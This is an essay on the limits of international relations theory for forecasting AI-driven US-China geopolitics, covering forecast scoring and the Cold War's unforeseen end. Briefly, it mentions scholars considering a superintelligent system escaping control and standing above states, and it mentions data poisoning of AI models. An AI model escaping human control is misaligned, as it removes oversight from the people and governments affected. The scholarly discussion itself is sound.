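# Limits of International Relations Theory for Forecasting AI Geopolitics

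## International relations theories and what forecasting with them means

International relations (IR) theories are general accounts of why states and other actors in world politics behave as they do. Scholars use them to explain, for example, why some rivalries end in war and others in a treaty. Three families of theory dominate the field. Realists argue that states, with no authority above them, compete for power or security. Liberals argue that trade, institutions and domestic politics can restrain conflict. Constructivists argue that shared ideas, identities and norms shape what states want and do. All three families took shape long before modern AI. Scholars and think tanks now use them to predict how AI will change world politics, especially relations between the United States and China.

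Much of this work concerns AI more capable than today's. Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and society would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Because the first term is defined by effects and the second by abilities, an AGI may not be transformative for years if putting its ideas to use depends on slow factory construction, permitting and procurement. Definitions also vary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the most competent humans, and reserves the term artificial superintelligence for systems far beyond that.

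As of December 2026, the strongest public models come from American companies. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail by some months. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, which Rendall and colleagues regard as arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own improvement. President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Washington repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Then in November 2026 it tightened them by requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Whether China is racing toward superintelligence at all is disputed.

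### What each school expects from AI

Realists start from anarchy, their word for the absence of a world government. Each state therefore has to protect itself, which produces the security dilemma. One government builds weapons for defense. Its neighbor can't be sure they are only for defense, so it builds weapons too, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent money without becoming safer, even though neither wanted a fight.

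Applied to AI, this reasoning implies a US-China race and a higher risk of war during it. Rendall and colleagues describe several routes to that war. Governments can't count algorithms the way they count missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead, and each may enter a crisis expecting to win. Fear of a sudden breakthrough by one country could also make the other quicker to attack. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the obvious place for such a war. They also give reasons to doubt the most extreme version, a preventive war to stop a rival's AI program. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

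Power transition theory, a related tradition, links the danger of a great war to the period when a dissatisfied rising state catches up with the leading one. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory suits the rivalry well because it already deals with the sources of national power, which AI may change.

Liberals point to forces that make conflict damaging or unnecessary. Firms that sell to another country lobby against breaking ties with it. Treaties and inspections let each side see whether the other is keeping its word, and a government that expects to bargain again next year has a reason not to cheat this year. Liberals would therefore expect countries to compete over AI within agreed limits. In *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, the security scholar Joe Burton writes that liberal theory can offer international rules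 for AI, more transparency about the technology, and gains that all sides can share. AI might itself strengthen the forces that liberals describe. Rapid growth could ease disputes over scarce resources, and Rendall and colleagues add that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements or let countries make promises they cannot break.

Constructivists ask why states fear each other. Alexander Wendt wrote that "anarchy is what states make of it," a phrase that War on the Rocks, a defense publication, has applied to language models. In his view, self-help among states grew out of their past dealings with each other, and a different history could have produced something else. His well-known example is that a handful of North Korean nuclear weapons worries the United States more than hundreds of British ones, because its relationship with each country matters more than the weapons themselves.

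On this view, talk of an AI race helps cause the race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the story that China is determined to achieve superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from US-associated actors, who constructed and promoted it. China may nevertheless feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. According to Burton's own research, talk of an existential threat from AI similarly helps generate funding for military AI projects. The constructivist forecast therefore depends on which story prevails in Washington and Beijing. However, the evidence that China is not racing comes mainly from its public statements and actions, which would look much the same if it had a secret program.

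Some analysts add a fourth approach. *What Do International Relations Theories Predict for the Future of U.S.-China Relations?* (Walt, 2024) adds individual leadership to the three schools, which allows for the possibility that a particular president or party leader determines the outcome.

### One school, opposite forecasts

Each school of international relations theory can support both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts, even though realism is easily associated with war and liberalism with peace. In *The Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2005), the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg sorted the debate into six positions, an optimistic and a pessimistic one for each school. Some realists expected stability, some liberals expected confrontation, and some constructivists thought things could go either way. A liberal who puts most weight on trade will tend to be hopeful, but one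 who puts most weight on the difference between a democracy and a one-party state may not be.

Realists agree that states live in anarchy and fear one another, but they disagree about how much power a state wants. Defensive realists hold that states seek security and will usually stop when they have enough power to be secure, since seeking more provokes other states. Offensive realists hold that a state can never be sure how much is enough, so dominance is the safest position. For a rising China, offensive realism predicts a long struggle for dominance in Asia, while defensive realism allows that China and the United States could reach a stable relationship. The political scientist Charles Glaser took the defensive view, which China-US Focus' *Will China's Rise Lead to War?* (2011) summarizes as grounds for optimism, so long as Washington does not exaggerate the risks of China's growing power.

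The same split appears in writing on AI, sometimes within a single document. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, attributes competition between states to the need for safety and explicitly not to "a desire for dominance". It also warns that states may race on AI in "destabilizing bids for economic and military dominance". These statements are compatible if dominance is a means to safety, but then the defensive assumption that states seek safety offers little reassurance.

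How much hangs on that assumption is clearest in work on promises. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them as independent states. In the models they draw on, a state has a hidden "type", here its willingness to exploit such a lead. Rivals cannot see the type, so they look for behavior that an aggressive state would find too expensive to fake. A public promise is one candidate. Write C for the cost of breaking the promise and G for what an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking it. The promise reassures only if

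C > G.

Ordinary diplomacy can sometimes meet this condition, because G is modest and a government that breaks its word suffers for it later. Powerful AI could raise G enormously. It could also shrink C, since other states may have few chances to punish a country that is far ahead of them. The type can also change, after an election or because so much power is tempting.

Patell and Guest do not forecast preventive war, because the inequality alone does not imply it. A rival government would also have to believe that AI can deliver such an advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that the United States would then use the advantage to destroy others. If the rival doubts any of these, a weaker promise may be enough to keep it from starting a war. The theory supplies a conditional forecast of what will happen if certain conditions hold, and a forecaster still has to judge whether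 they do.

### A theory, a forecaster and a model

That leaves three different things that people call "what IR predicts".

A theory is the general account, such as the security dilemma. It has no date in it and no probability.

A theorist's personal forecast adds judgment about a particular case to theory. Yan Xuetong, an IR scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a book of forecasts for the decade to 2035. The forecasts summarized in *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026) include intense but managed competition between China and the United States, a lower risk of direct war, and a growing contest over digital technology and AI. These claims no doubt draw on Yan's theoretical commitments, but also on a career of watching Chinese politics and a good deal of intuition. If the forecasts fail, any of these may be the reason.

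A statistical model turns measurements into an estimate by a fixed rule. In a 2023 book on AI and IR theories, Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala built one for the "AI balance of power", using countries' innovation scores, number of AI patents, and technology exports relative to rivals. Arsenault (2023), in *Review*, objects that patents differ too much in purpose and capability for a count to mean much. Realists could accept this criticism of the measurements and still believe that relative power drives world politics.

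A correct forecast does not by itself show that a theory is right. A scholar can correctly predict a crisis for the wrong reasons, and a model can fit past data without containing any real theory.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it answers a definite question and states a probability, as in "There is a 90% chance that the two governments will sign an AI agreement by the end of next year." A forecast such as "Tensions will rise" cannot be scored because no outcome would count against it.

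The usual measure is the Brier score. Take the stated probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the result, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p each stated probability and o the matching outcome. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not, so one miss at 90% adds as much to the total as 81 hits at 90%. A person who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

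A forecasting score means little without something to compare it with. One comparison is the base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable cases. Another is the no-change baseline, which always predicts that things will stay as they are. As a hypothetical example, if a certain kind of military crisis breaks out in 5 of every 100 comparable years, someone who gives the base rate of 5% every year will average about 0.048, and someone who always predicts no crisis will average 0.05. An expert who thinks the risk is higher and says 20% every year will average 0.07. That is much better than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%, but worse than always predicting no crisis, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

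A percentage of correct predictions is hard to interpret without a baseline. Yan reviewed an earlier set of predictions, which ran to 2023, and found 82.3% of them accurate. That figure could be unimpressive if most of the questions had a safe answer, or remarkable if most were hard.

Base rates have their own weakness, because a forecaster must decide which cases are comparable. No country has ever acquired superintelligence before its rivals, so the forecaster has to use a broader category instead, such as arms races or rising powers, and these may give different rates.

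### Assumptions under strain, and whether scholars need new theory

Forecasts that apply IR theory to AI commonly rely on three assumptions. One is that change is gradual enough for governments to react, by finding allies or negotiating. But in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These are opinions, and the sceptics' point about procurement and production counts against them.

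The theories also assume that governments can observe one another's capabilities, at least roughly. AI software is hard to observe and easy to copy, and even its developers measure its abilities imprecisely.

The last is that humans make the decisions. Realists write about leaders weighing risks, liberals about voters and firms, and constructivists about people with identities. Militaries could hand some of these decisions to machines, and Rendall and colleagues also consider the possibility that a superintelligent system escapes control and ends up above all states. The theorist Erskine calls what is emerging "synthetic agency" and argues that scholars must analyze it to theorize the future of world politics.

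In November 2023, ten scholars debated whether AI calls for new theory at a workshop held by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defense think tank. According to Hüsch's *Disruptive Technologies Workshop Report*, they also discussed the lessons of earlier technologies. They placed themselves at widely different points on a line from "no new framework needed" to "new framework needed". One thought AI had far more in common with earlier inventions than the literature implies, at least until AGI arrives. Another pointed out that companies own the development of AI, unlike that of nuclear weapons, which fits poorly with theories built around states. They also disagreed about whether prediction is the job of IR theory at all.

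RUSI's journal then published an exchange on the subject, *Analytical Frameworks and the Geopolitics of AI* (Payne, Watts and colleagues, 2024), with short pieces by Kenneth Payne, Tom Watts, Elke Schwarz, Valentina Amuso and Burton. In the title of his piece, Watts urges IR scholars to approach AI with caution. Amuso asks in hers whether planning for AI really needs IR theories.

Burton defends the existing theories, arguing that realism, liberalism and the critical approaches all explain something about AI, but he says scholars need to refine them and read as much computer science as IR. He gives the example of data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. Computer scientists have written about it at length, but almost nobody has studied its political causes and consequences. Without that kind of work, he warns, the field will stagnate.

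Payne had more radical expectations in a separate RUSI commentary, *Reimagining Geopolitics in the Age of AI*. It argues that AI would change relations between states, as electricity and computers did, even if its effects went no deeper than theirs. But Payne also calls AI "a decision-making technology" and expects a non-human intelligence to help shape human affairs for the first time. Burton acknowledges that the explanatory power of the old theories depends on technologies being embedded in human, social and political systems. The two could therefore agree about much of present-day AI and still disagree about a system that makes strategic choices by itself.

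The disagreement extends beyond RUSI. *Tech-tonic shift*, an essay in the Indian foreign affairs magazine *India's World*, holds that AI is "not untheorizable" because, on current evidence, it is unlikely to change international relations fundamentally. *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), a Chinese paper from Fudan University, instead describes AI as a challenge to traditional theory, and as turning from a tool that states use into part of the structure they act within. Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a literature review in the same issue of the RUSI Journal, finds that much of the research applies well-established concepts to the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, while newer strands stretch those concepts. This is weak evidence that the concepts will remain useful, since scholars would probably try familiar ones first in either case.

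## Whether the theories are meant to predict

The scholars at the RUSI workshop disagreed about whether IR theory is meant to predict, continuing an old argument in the philosophy of science over whether explaining an event and predicting it take the same kind of reasoning. If they do, a theory that explains past wars should help with predicting future ones; otherwise, it could explain those wars well and still be of little use for forecasting what China will do with advanced AI.

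### Explanation and prediction as one argument

The classic case for treating them as the same comes from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. On their account, an explanation is an argument whose premises describe the conditions before an event and the general laws that apply. The event follows from them:

conditions (C₁ … Cₖ) + laws (L₁ … Lᵣ) → event (E)

Their example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury dips before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, leaving more room inside. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew the conditions and the laws could have predicted the dip.

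Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The premises must imply the event, the laws must be necessary to the argument, and the premises must be both testable and true. None of these depends on when someone makes the argument. The same argument is an explanation if a scientist finds the premises after learning of the event, and a prediction if the scientist derives the event from them before it happens. An explanation is therefore fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction.

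Many ordinary explanations fail this test. In the fall of 1946 the price of cotton fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers blamed a big speculator in New Orleans who had started to sell, and smaller ones who panicked and followed. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that this explanation relies on laws about supply, demand and how people protect their money, which nobody could state precisely. Explanations in IR are usually more like the cotton example than the thermometer example. A historian may say that a government went to war because it feared a rising neighbor, but plenty of governments have feared a rising neighbor and stayed at peace.

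Expecting strict laws of world politics is probably unrealistic. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel 1962) also allows for inductive explanations, in which the premises make an event likely without guaranteeing it.

Other philosophers rejected the symmetry itself. A falling barometer lets a sailor predict a storm but does not explain the storm. Michael Scriven gave the reverse example of paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, so the syphilis explains it, but most untreated patients never do, so the best prediction for any one patient is that it won't happen. Great wars could be like this. If they broke out only during power shifts, but most power shifts ended peacefully, a theorist could explain a war by the power shift and still have been right to predict peace. But even that theory implies that no great war will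 start without a power shift, which can be tested.

Philosophers have not settled whether explanation and prediction are symmetrical. James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett note in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies* (1996) that IR scholars who reject the symmetry have cited a 1989 essay by Philip Kitcher as their authority. Merrilee Salmon, writing in the same volume as Kitcher, concluded that no critic had shown that the social sciences need entirely different methods from the physical sciences.

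### Waltz's theory of patterns

Kenneth Waltz gave IR its best-known defense of theory that predicts little. His 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* founded structural realism, which explains state behavior by the pressures that anarchy and the distribution of power put on every state. The political scientist Colin Elman later asked whether such theories could also account for the foreign policies of particular countries. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) replied, "My old horse cannot run the course," meaning that his theory could not do this.

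The theory treats each state as a single actor that wants to survive. It explains why states in similar positions behave similarly, even if one is a democracy and the other a dictatorship. Explaining why they behave differently requires a separate theory of governments. Waltz concedes that a theory of international politics can explain what a state does only when outside pressures outweigh its internal disposition, which he says seldom happens.

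He compares the theory to economics. In a perfectly competitive market, firms have to do what the market requires, so economists can predict their behavior precisely. In a market with only a few large firms, each has room to maneuver, so economists can say useful things about them but nothing for certain. World politics resembles the second kind of market. A structural realist might therefore expect both the United States and China to invest heavily in AI, since each fears falling behind, but be unable to predict whether they will sign an AI treaty in 2028.

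Elman discussed ways to get better predictions, such as adding domestic politics to the theory. Waltz answered that a theory is not a collection of variables, and that adding states' motives or the threats they face would produce a different theory. He said predictions come from analysis, which combines a theory with "all sorts of information, along with a lot of good judgment". According to Jackson, in *Analyticism*, scholars supplemented Waltz's sparse account to make falsifiable predictions about particular states, despite his strong warnings. Forecasts of war over AI also supplement the theory when they bring in chip factories, Taiwan and the beliefs of particular leaders.

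Waltz also thought the theory would no longer apply if its subject disappeared. In 2000 he wrote that if the international system were transformed, the past would no longer be a guide to the future. He did not think that democracy, trade or institutions had transformed it. But a superintelligent system that came to stand above all states would end anarchy, and structural realism would then offer no guidance on what came next.

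Waltz's position is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test. If a state does something unexpected, a defender can always say that internal politics outweighed outside pressure in that case. To rule this out, the theorist would have to say beforehand when outside pressure will be stronger, and that requires information Waltz leaves out of the theory.

### Open systems and actors who react

Waltz held that theory alone cannot predict foreign policy. Some scholars go further and doubt that any amount of added information would be enough. In *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argue that world politics is an open system, where new causes keep arriving and an old cause may have a different effect when combined with new ones. The solar system is nearly closed. Very little from outside disturbs the planets,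 so astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead. The four scholars recommend evolutionary biology as a better model than physics, and scenarios in place of single predictions.

People also make choices and invent things. As Scientific American's *Is Economics More Like History Than Physics?* puts it, "Nothing in physics chooses." A pattern in past behavior can vanish once people behave differently.

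Openness is a matter of degree, though. Weather forecasters do well for several days and poorly for several months, and something similar could be true of politics. Bueno de Mesquita, a strong believer in prediction, concedes in *Judging Judgment* (2010) that statistical methods are bad at foreseeing fundamental breaks with the past. He thinks past patterns are especially likely to break down when decision makers face high stakes. That is a problem for AI forecasts, which often concern both high stakes and a break with the past.

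States also react to one another, which makes prediction harder. Robert Jervis, in *System Effects* (1997), defined a system as a set of connected parts in which a change to one changes others, and in which the whole behaves differently from its parts. Anything a government does in such a system has more than one effect. Controls on chip exports might slow Chinese laboratories, but they might also push Beijing to build its own chip industry, which would change how much each side depends on Taiwan.

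States can also react to theories about themselves. Monteiro (2012), in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing*, illustrates this with Jervis's "domino theory paradox". Domino theory holds that if a government gives way on one issue, it will look weak and rivals will challenge it elsewhere. Leaders who believe the theory act tough after a concession. Their rivals then stay quiet, and the theory looks false because the leaders believed it. Offensive realism could look false for the same reason. If leaders learn from it that every bid for global dominance has failed, they might stop trying. Constructivists worry about the reverse case, in which talk of an AI race helps bring one about.

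Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for scoring experts' forecasts, argues that game theory is a poor forecasting tool because a forecaster also has to know how far ahead other people will think. He uses the example of a *Financial Times* contest that asked readers for a number between 0 and 100, with a prize for the guess closest to two-thirds of the average guess. Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should answer about 33. If everybody reasons that way, the best answer is about 22, and repeating the reasoning eventually leads to 0. The actual answer was around 18. Bueno de Mesquita objects that the readers were playing a different game. They wanted to win a trip, and a clever reader might avoid 0 so as not to share the prize draw with many others. The objection is fair, but it supports Tetlock's broader point, since a theorist who misunderstands which game people are playing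 will still forecast wrongly.

People's mistakes also make prediction harder. *System effects and the problem of prediction* (Friedman, 2012) argues that scholars cannot predict the errors people will make if those errors rest on information the scholars lack or would interpret differently. For example, a government that overestimates its rival's AI could start a crisis that a correct model of the balance of power would not have predicted.

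In 2012 Jervis called his own stance on prediction ambiguous, though he added that when nobody can see around the bend, "perhaps it is better not to try". *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* quotes this alongside a reply by Tetlock, Horowitz and Herrmann, who argued that system effects still leave pockets of predictability. Monteiro thinks scholars can study whether an action makes a result more likely on average, even if it has many other effects. He asks whether anyone would want to forget everything written about nuclear deterrence just because the evidence is thin. Probably nobody would, but that shows only that the work is useful to people, not that its forecasts are right.

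I find the domino paradox less damaging than it first appears —

 a conditional version of the theory survives it. "If a government makes a concession and then does nothing to restore its reputation, rivals will challenge it" could still be true. The trouble is that worried leaders rarely do nothing, so scholars rarely get to test it.

### Prediction as a test

Ray and Russett base their defense of prediction on conditional statements of this kind. They were answering critics who took the failure to foresee the end of the Cold War as a sign that IR theory and its scientific methods were fruitless. They reply that a prediction is a contingent statement about the future. They call an unconditional statement, such as "World War III will begin at 2 p.m. on 11 October 1997", a prophecy, and argue that no science should have to supply prophecies. One of their examples is democratic peace theory,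 which holds that democracies rarely fight each other and implies that tensions in a confrontation should fall significantly if the autocratic side becomes more democratic.

Predictions are valuable partly because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. A theorist explaining a past war can choose which facts to stress until the theory seems to account for it, but a theorist predicting a war doesn't yet know which facts will be needed.

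Bueno de Mesquita argues that a good forecasting method should beat the available alternatives, correctly predict outcomes that are unknown when the forecast is made, and be teachable, so that other people can repeat its success. He argues that expert knowledge of the facts can't replace such a method. During the Cold War, liberals and conservatives looked at the same American and Soviet arsenals but made different predictions, partly because of their politics. Liberals predicted a spiral toward destruction unless treaties stopped it, and conservatives predicted that strong deterrence would keep the peace.

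He offers his own game-theoretic models as proof that better forecasting is possible. The published applications include European Union decisions and the implementation of Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement. These were negotiations over known issues in which an analyst could list the participants and what they wanted, whereas few questions about transformative AI are so well defined.

### How much a correct forecast shows

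Bayes' rule says how far a result should change someone's confidence in two rival theories:

new odds = old odds × (probability A gave the event ÷ probability B gave it)

Suppose theory A implies a 60% chance of a US-China AI treaty within five years, theory B implies a 40% chance, and an observer initially considers the two theories equally likely to be correct. If the two governments sign a treaty in that time, the observer's confidence in A rises only from 50% to 60%. If they don't, it falls to 40%.

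A result can support a theory only if the opposite result would have counted against it. Suppose A's supporters would have claimed either result as a success. The chances of a treaty and of no treaty must add up to 100%, so A cannot have made both likely. Since its supporters were certain to claim success, their claim carries no information, and the odds stay even.

More extreme probabilities would better distinguish the two theories. If theory A had implied a 95% chance of a treaty and theory B 5%, a treaty would raise confidence in A to 95%. Many modest forecasts could also distinguish them. If A implied 60% and B 40% on each of 50 independent questions, and 30 of the events happened, the odds in favor of A would be about 58 to 1, but world politics does not produce 50 independent AI treaties.

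The calculation also assumes that the 60% follows from theory A. Suppose there is only an even chance that it does, and that otherwise A implies 40%, as B does. The probability A gives a treaty is then effectively 50%, and a treaty raises confidence in A to only 56%. The rest of the credit belongs to whatever the forecaster added to A to get 60%.

This helps explain Tetlock's middle position in *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024). He thinks it is unfair to fault IR theories for not making falsifiable forecasts, because testing them properly requires holding other things equal, which is nearly impossible in geopolitics. But he thinks it is reasonable to examine the forecasting records of theorists who enter high-stakes policy debates. How well a realist forecasts is weak evidence about whether realism is true, but much better evidence about how far to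 trust that person's claims about what a policy will achieve.

The difference makes sense because policy advice, like Yan's forecasts, mixes theory with judgment, and a forecasting record measures the two together. Such a record is still an imperfect guide for AI, because someone who has forecast elections and ceasefires well may have no special skill at judging a fast-changing technology.

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) also propose that rival schools stake their reputations by negotiating "Bayesian reputational bets" on issues that divide them. In the example, supporters of A and B would agree on the 60% and the 40%, and on how much a treaty should change their minds, before anyone knew the result.

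### When a theorist recommends a policy

A scholar who only explains past patterns can reasonably decline to forecast, but this is harder for one who tells a government what to do. Advice to choose one policy over another normally implies that the first will probably turn out better, which is a forecast of what would happen under each. Glaser's warning against exaggerating China's power, for example, implies that doing so would make conflict more likely.

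The forecasts behind advice can be modest. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking does not claim to know whether the patient will get cancer, only that stopping lowers the risk. Waltz's objection to unambiguous predictions therefore doesn't rule out giving advice. But the adviser needs some reason to think one choice is less risky than another.

In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, concludes that the greatest virtue of Waltz's theory is normative, because it explains how the world should work rather than how it does. Normative claims can still rest on forecasts. If a realist says that states should balance against powerful rivals, the obvious reason is that doing so will make them safer, which is a conditional forecast.

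A theorist could instead say that the advice comes from judgment rather than the theory. That is consistent with Waltz, but then the theory gives the advice little authority, and a policymaker should ask about the theorist's record.

Advice based on principle is an exception because it doesn't require a forecast. Jervis suggested in 2012 that accepting the limits of knowledge can leave people freer to act on their ideals. For example, a government might refuse to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch because it believes a human being should answer for that decision, whatever the consequences. Most arguments about AI strategy, however, depend on forecasts. People recommend export controls, treaties or faster development because of what they expect each to bring about.

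Such advice is difficult to score because a government can follow only one policy at a time. If Washington tightens its chip controls and no war follows, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had loosened them. But the adviser can forecast the results of the tighter controls, such as how far behind Chinese models will be in two years, and give a probability for each forecast.

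## The failure to foresee the end of the Cold War

Between 1985 and 1991 the Soviet Union gave up its rivalry with the United States and its control of Eastern Europe, and then broke apart. Hardly any IR scholars had forecast this, although many studied the rivalry. The episode has become the standard example for people who doubt that IR theories can be used to forecast large changes.

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. From mid-1988 the Communist Party began to give up its monopoly on power, and in March 1989 Soviet citizens voted in their first partly free elections in more than 70 years. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe that year, and Moscow did not send troops to save them. In November 1990 a conference in Paris marked what Freedman calls the formal end of the Cold War. Hardliners tried and failed to seize power in August 1991. Ukrainians voted for independence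 on December 1, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the month.

Experts missed the timing, the peaceful retreat and the collapse of the state, though a forecaster could have been right about one of these and wrong about the others. Kramer (2025), in *The Soviet system, the Soviet state, and Western expertise on the USSR*, distinguishes the Soviet system, meaning one-party rule and a state-run economy, from the Soviet state, the union of fifteen republics. The system could have ended while most of the state survived. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, hoped to hold a larger union together under Russian control until Ukraine's vote for independence made that impossible. Someone who correctly predicted the end of Soviet communism might still have expected Moscow to govern Ukraine in 1995.

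According to Kramer, nearly all Western specialists misjudged the size and speed of the changes, and many predicted that hardliners would overthrow Gorbachev. Hardliners did try, but the failure of their attempt sped up the changes they wanted to stop. Kramer largely excuses the specialists because Gorbachev did not foresee the changes either. Gorbachev nearly lost the leadership to Viktor Grishin in 1985, did not take office intending radical political reform, and probably would not have attempted it if his early economic measures had worked. A forecaster in 1984 would have had to anticipate all of this.

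### Gaddis's criticism

The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis published the best-known criticism of this failure, "International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War", in the winter of 1992–93. He thought that theorists who claimed their approach gave them foresight should have foreseen an event this important, and he examined the behavioral, structural and evolutionary approaches.

Behaviorists gathered data on large numbers of wars and crises and looked for regularities, but their findings implied little about how one particular rivalry would end. Waltz, the most influential of the structuralists, had argued that a world with two superpowers was unusually stable, which gave his readers little reason to expect either superpower to withdraw. Evolutionary theorists looked for long-run trends or cycles in history. Those who saw cycles generally expected a change of leading power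 to bring a great war. Others thought that major war was dying out, which was closer to what happened, but they could not say when or how the Cold War would end.

Gaddis blamed the ambition to imitate natural science. *Understanding the End of the Cold War* (Kitchen 2010) summarizes his argument as saying that IR scholars clung to determinism while the sciences were embracing unpredictability. Theorists had looked for simple laws that would make world politics predictable, but natural scientists studying chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow into large ones, had accepted that they could not predict everything. Gaddis also made the more specific complaint, quoted in *The Future as Arbiter of Theoretical Controversies*, that the second most powerful state on earth "did voluntarily give up power", although IR theorists had insisted that this could never happen.

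The complaint about Soviet power is stronger than the one about scientific method, because scholars who used traditional methods did no better. The historian Paul Kennedy predicted in 1987 that the Soviet empire would continue. Stephanson points out in *Simplicissimus* that Gaddis himself had celebrated the stability of the Cold War in *The Long Peace* just as the conflict was ending. To show that scientific ambition caused the failure, Gaddis would have needed a group of scholars with less of that ambition who did foresee the end.

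J. David Singer, whom Gaddis treated as the leading behaviorist, made this point in his reply, *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*. He also objected that the three approaches overlap, and said he identified with all of them. His main defense was that behaviorists had hardly looked for signs that the Cold War was ending. They were searching for patterns across many countries and a century or more of history, and few studied Soviet foreign policy. Singer and his colleagues had discussed a study of how armed rivalries had wound down since 1815, but never carried it out. He thought rigorous researchers would have been the first to notice the signs if they had paid attention. This is possible, but nobody can check it, and a field that doesn't study the most dangerous rivalry of its time has a problem whatever its methods.

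### Four ways to defend the field

Ted Hopf debated Gaddis in the same journal. In Kitchen's account, Hopf thought that the sociology of the discipline, more than its theories, had kept scholars from asking the right questions. Singer described some of the pressures on young American researchers, who needed grants, jobs and publications, and whose seniors mostly shared the official view of a strong and expanding Soviet Union. Singer turned down an invitation to a 1985 conference on what might follow the Soviet Union, partly because the Unification Church sponsored it and ardent cold warriors were attending. When he later read the four volumes it produced, he decided that the work was serious and that he owed the organizers an apology.

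In *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, Michael Cox (2009) blames Soviet studies rather than IR. He argues that experts misunderstood how the Soviet system worked, and that most of them concluded it would endure whatever its problems. If he is right, even a perfect theory of world politics would have produced a bad forecast, because forecasters would have applied it using bad information about one of the two superpowers. But this only partly excuses structural theories, which leave out domestic politics, because a change inside one state transformed the whole international system.

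In a 1994–95 article, William Wohlforth defended a revised version of realism, arguing that a great power that sees itself falling far behind may retreat without a fight. On this account, the Soviet Union retreated because it was losing ground to the United States and its allies and could no longer afford the competition. *The end of the Cold War after 20 years* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 2011) reports his view that such a retreat is neither surprising nor especially new in the history of great powers.

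James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett were not persuaded by Wohlforth's explanation. They noted that Wohlforth himself admitted that realism mostly pointed to a violent end, and that he offered his explanation only after the event. They also questioned the order of events, since Soviet military and industrial strength arguably fell behind only after the Cold War was over, whereas Soviet politics had changed earlier. On a standard ten-point index of democracy, the Soviet Union scored 0 in 1986, 5 in 1989 and 7 in 1991. Wohlforth's supporters can reasonably answer that leaders act on the decline they expect as well as on past decline, but the explanation then depends on what Soviet leaders believed about the future, which makes it harder to test.

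Ray and Russett argued that forecasting had worked better than Gaddis allowed. They cited Bueno de Mesquita's game-theoretic models, which a consulting firm had used to forecast the break-up of the Soviet Union. However, the firm made that forecast shortly after the August 1991 coup attempt, when several republics were already trying to leave and the break-up was only about four months away.

Their better example is a conditional forecast from a 1981 textbook by Russett and Harvey Starr. The book described the nationalities' suppressed desire for self-determination as a major barrier to Soviet liberalization, and warned that liberalization could revive separatist movements and split up "the world's last great colonial empire". This is close to what happened. But Russett and Starr did not say liberalization was likely, and the barrier they described was a reason to expect Soviet leaders to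 avoid it.

Ray and Russett also argued in 1996 that if democratization had improved Russia's relations with Washington, a return to autocracy should damage them. Relations did deteriorate badly as Russia became more autocratic. Realists can also explain this by NATO's expansion or Russia's recovery, so it is only modest evidence for the democratic peace.

### Randall Collins and other partial successes

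The sociologist Randall Collins came closest to a theory-based forecast of Soviet decline. Sanderson (1995) reported on a sociology mailing list that Collins wrote an essay around 1980 predicting that the Soviet empire would collapse from overextension, and that he published it in a 1986 book. Many Western analysts at that time worried about Soviet strength.

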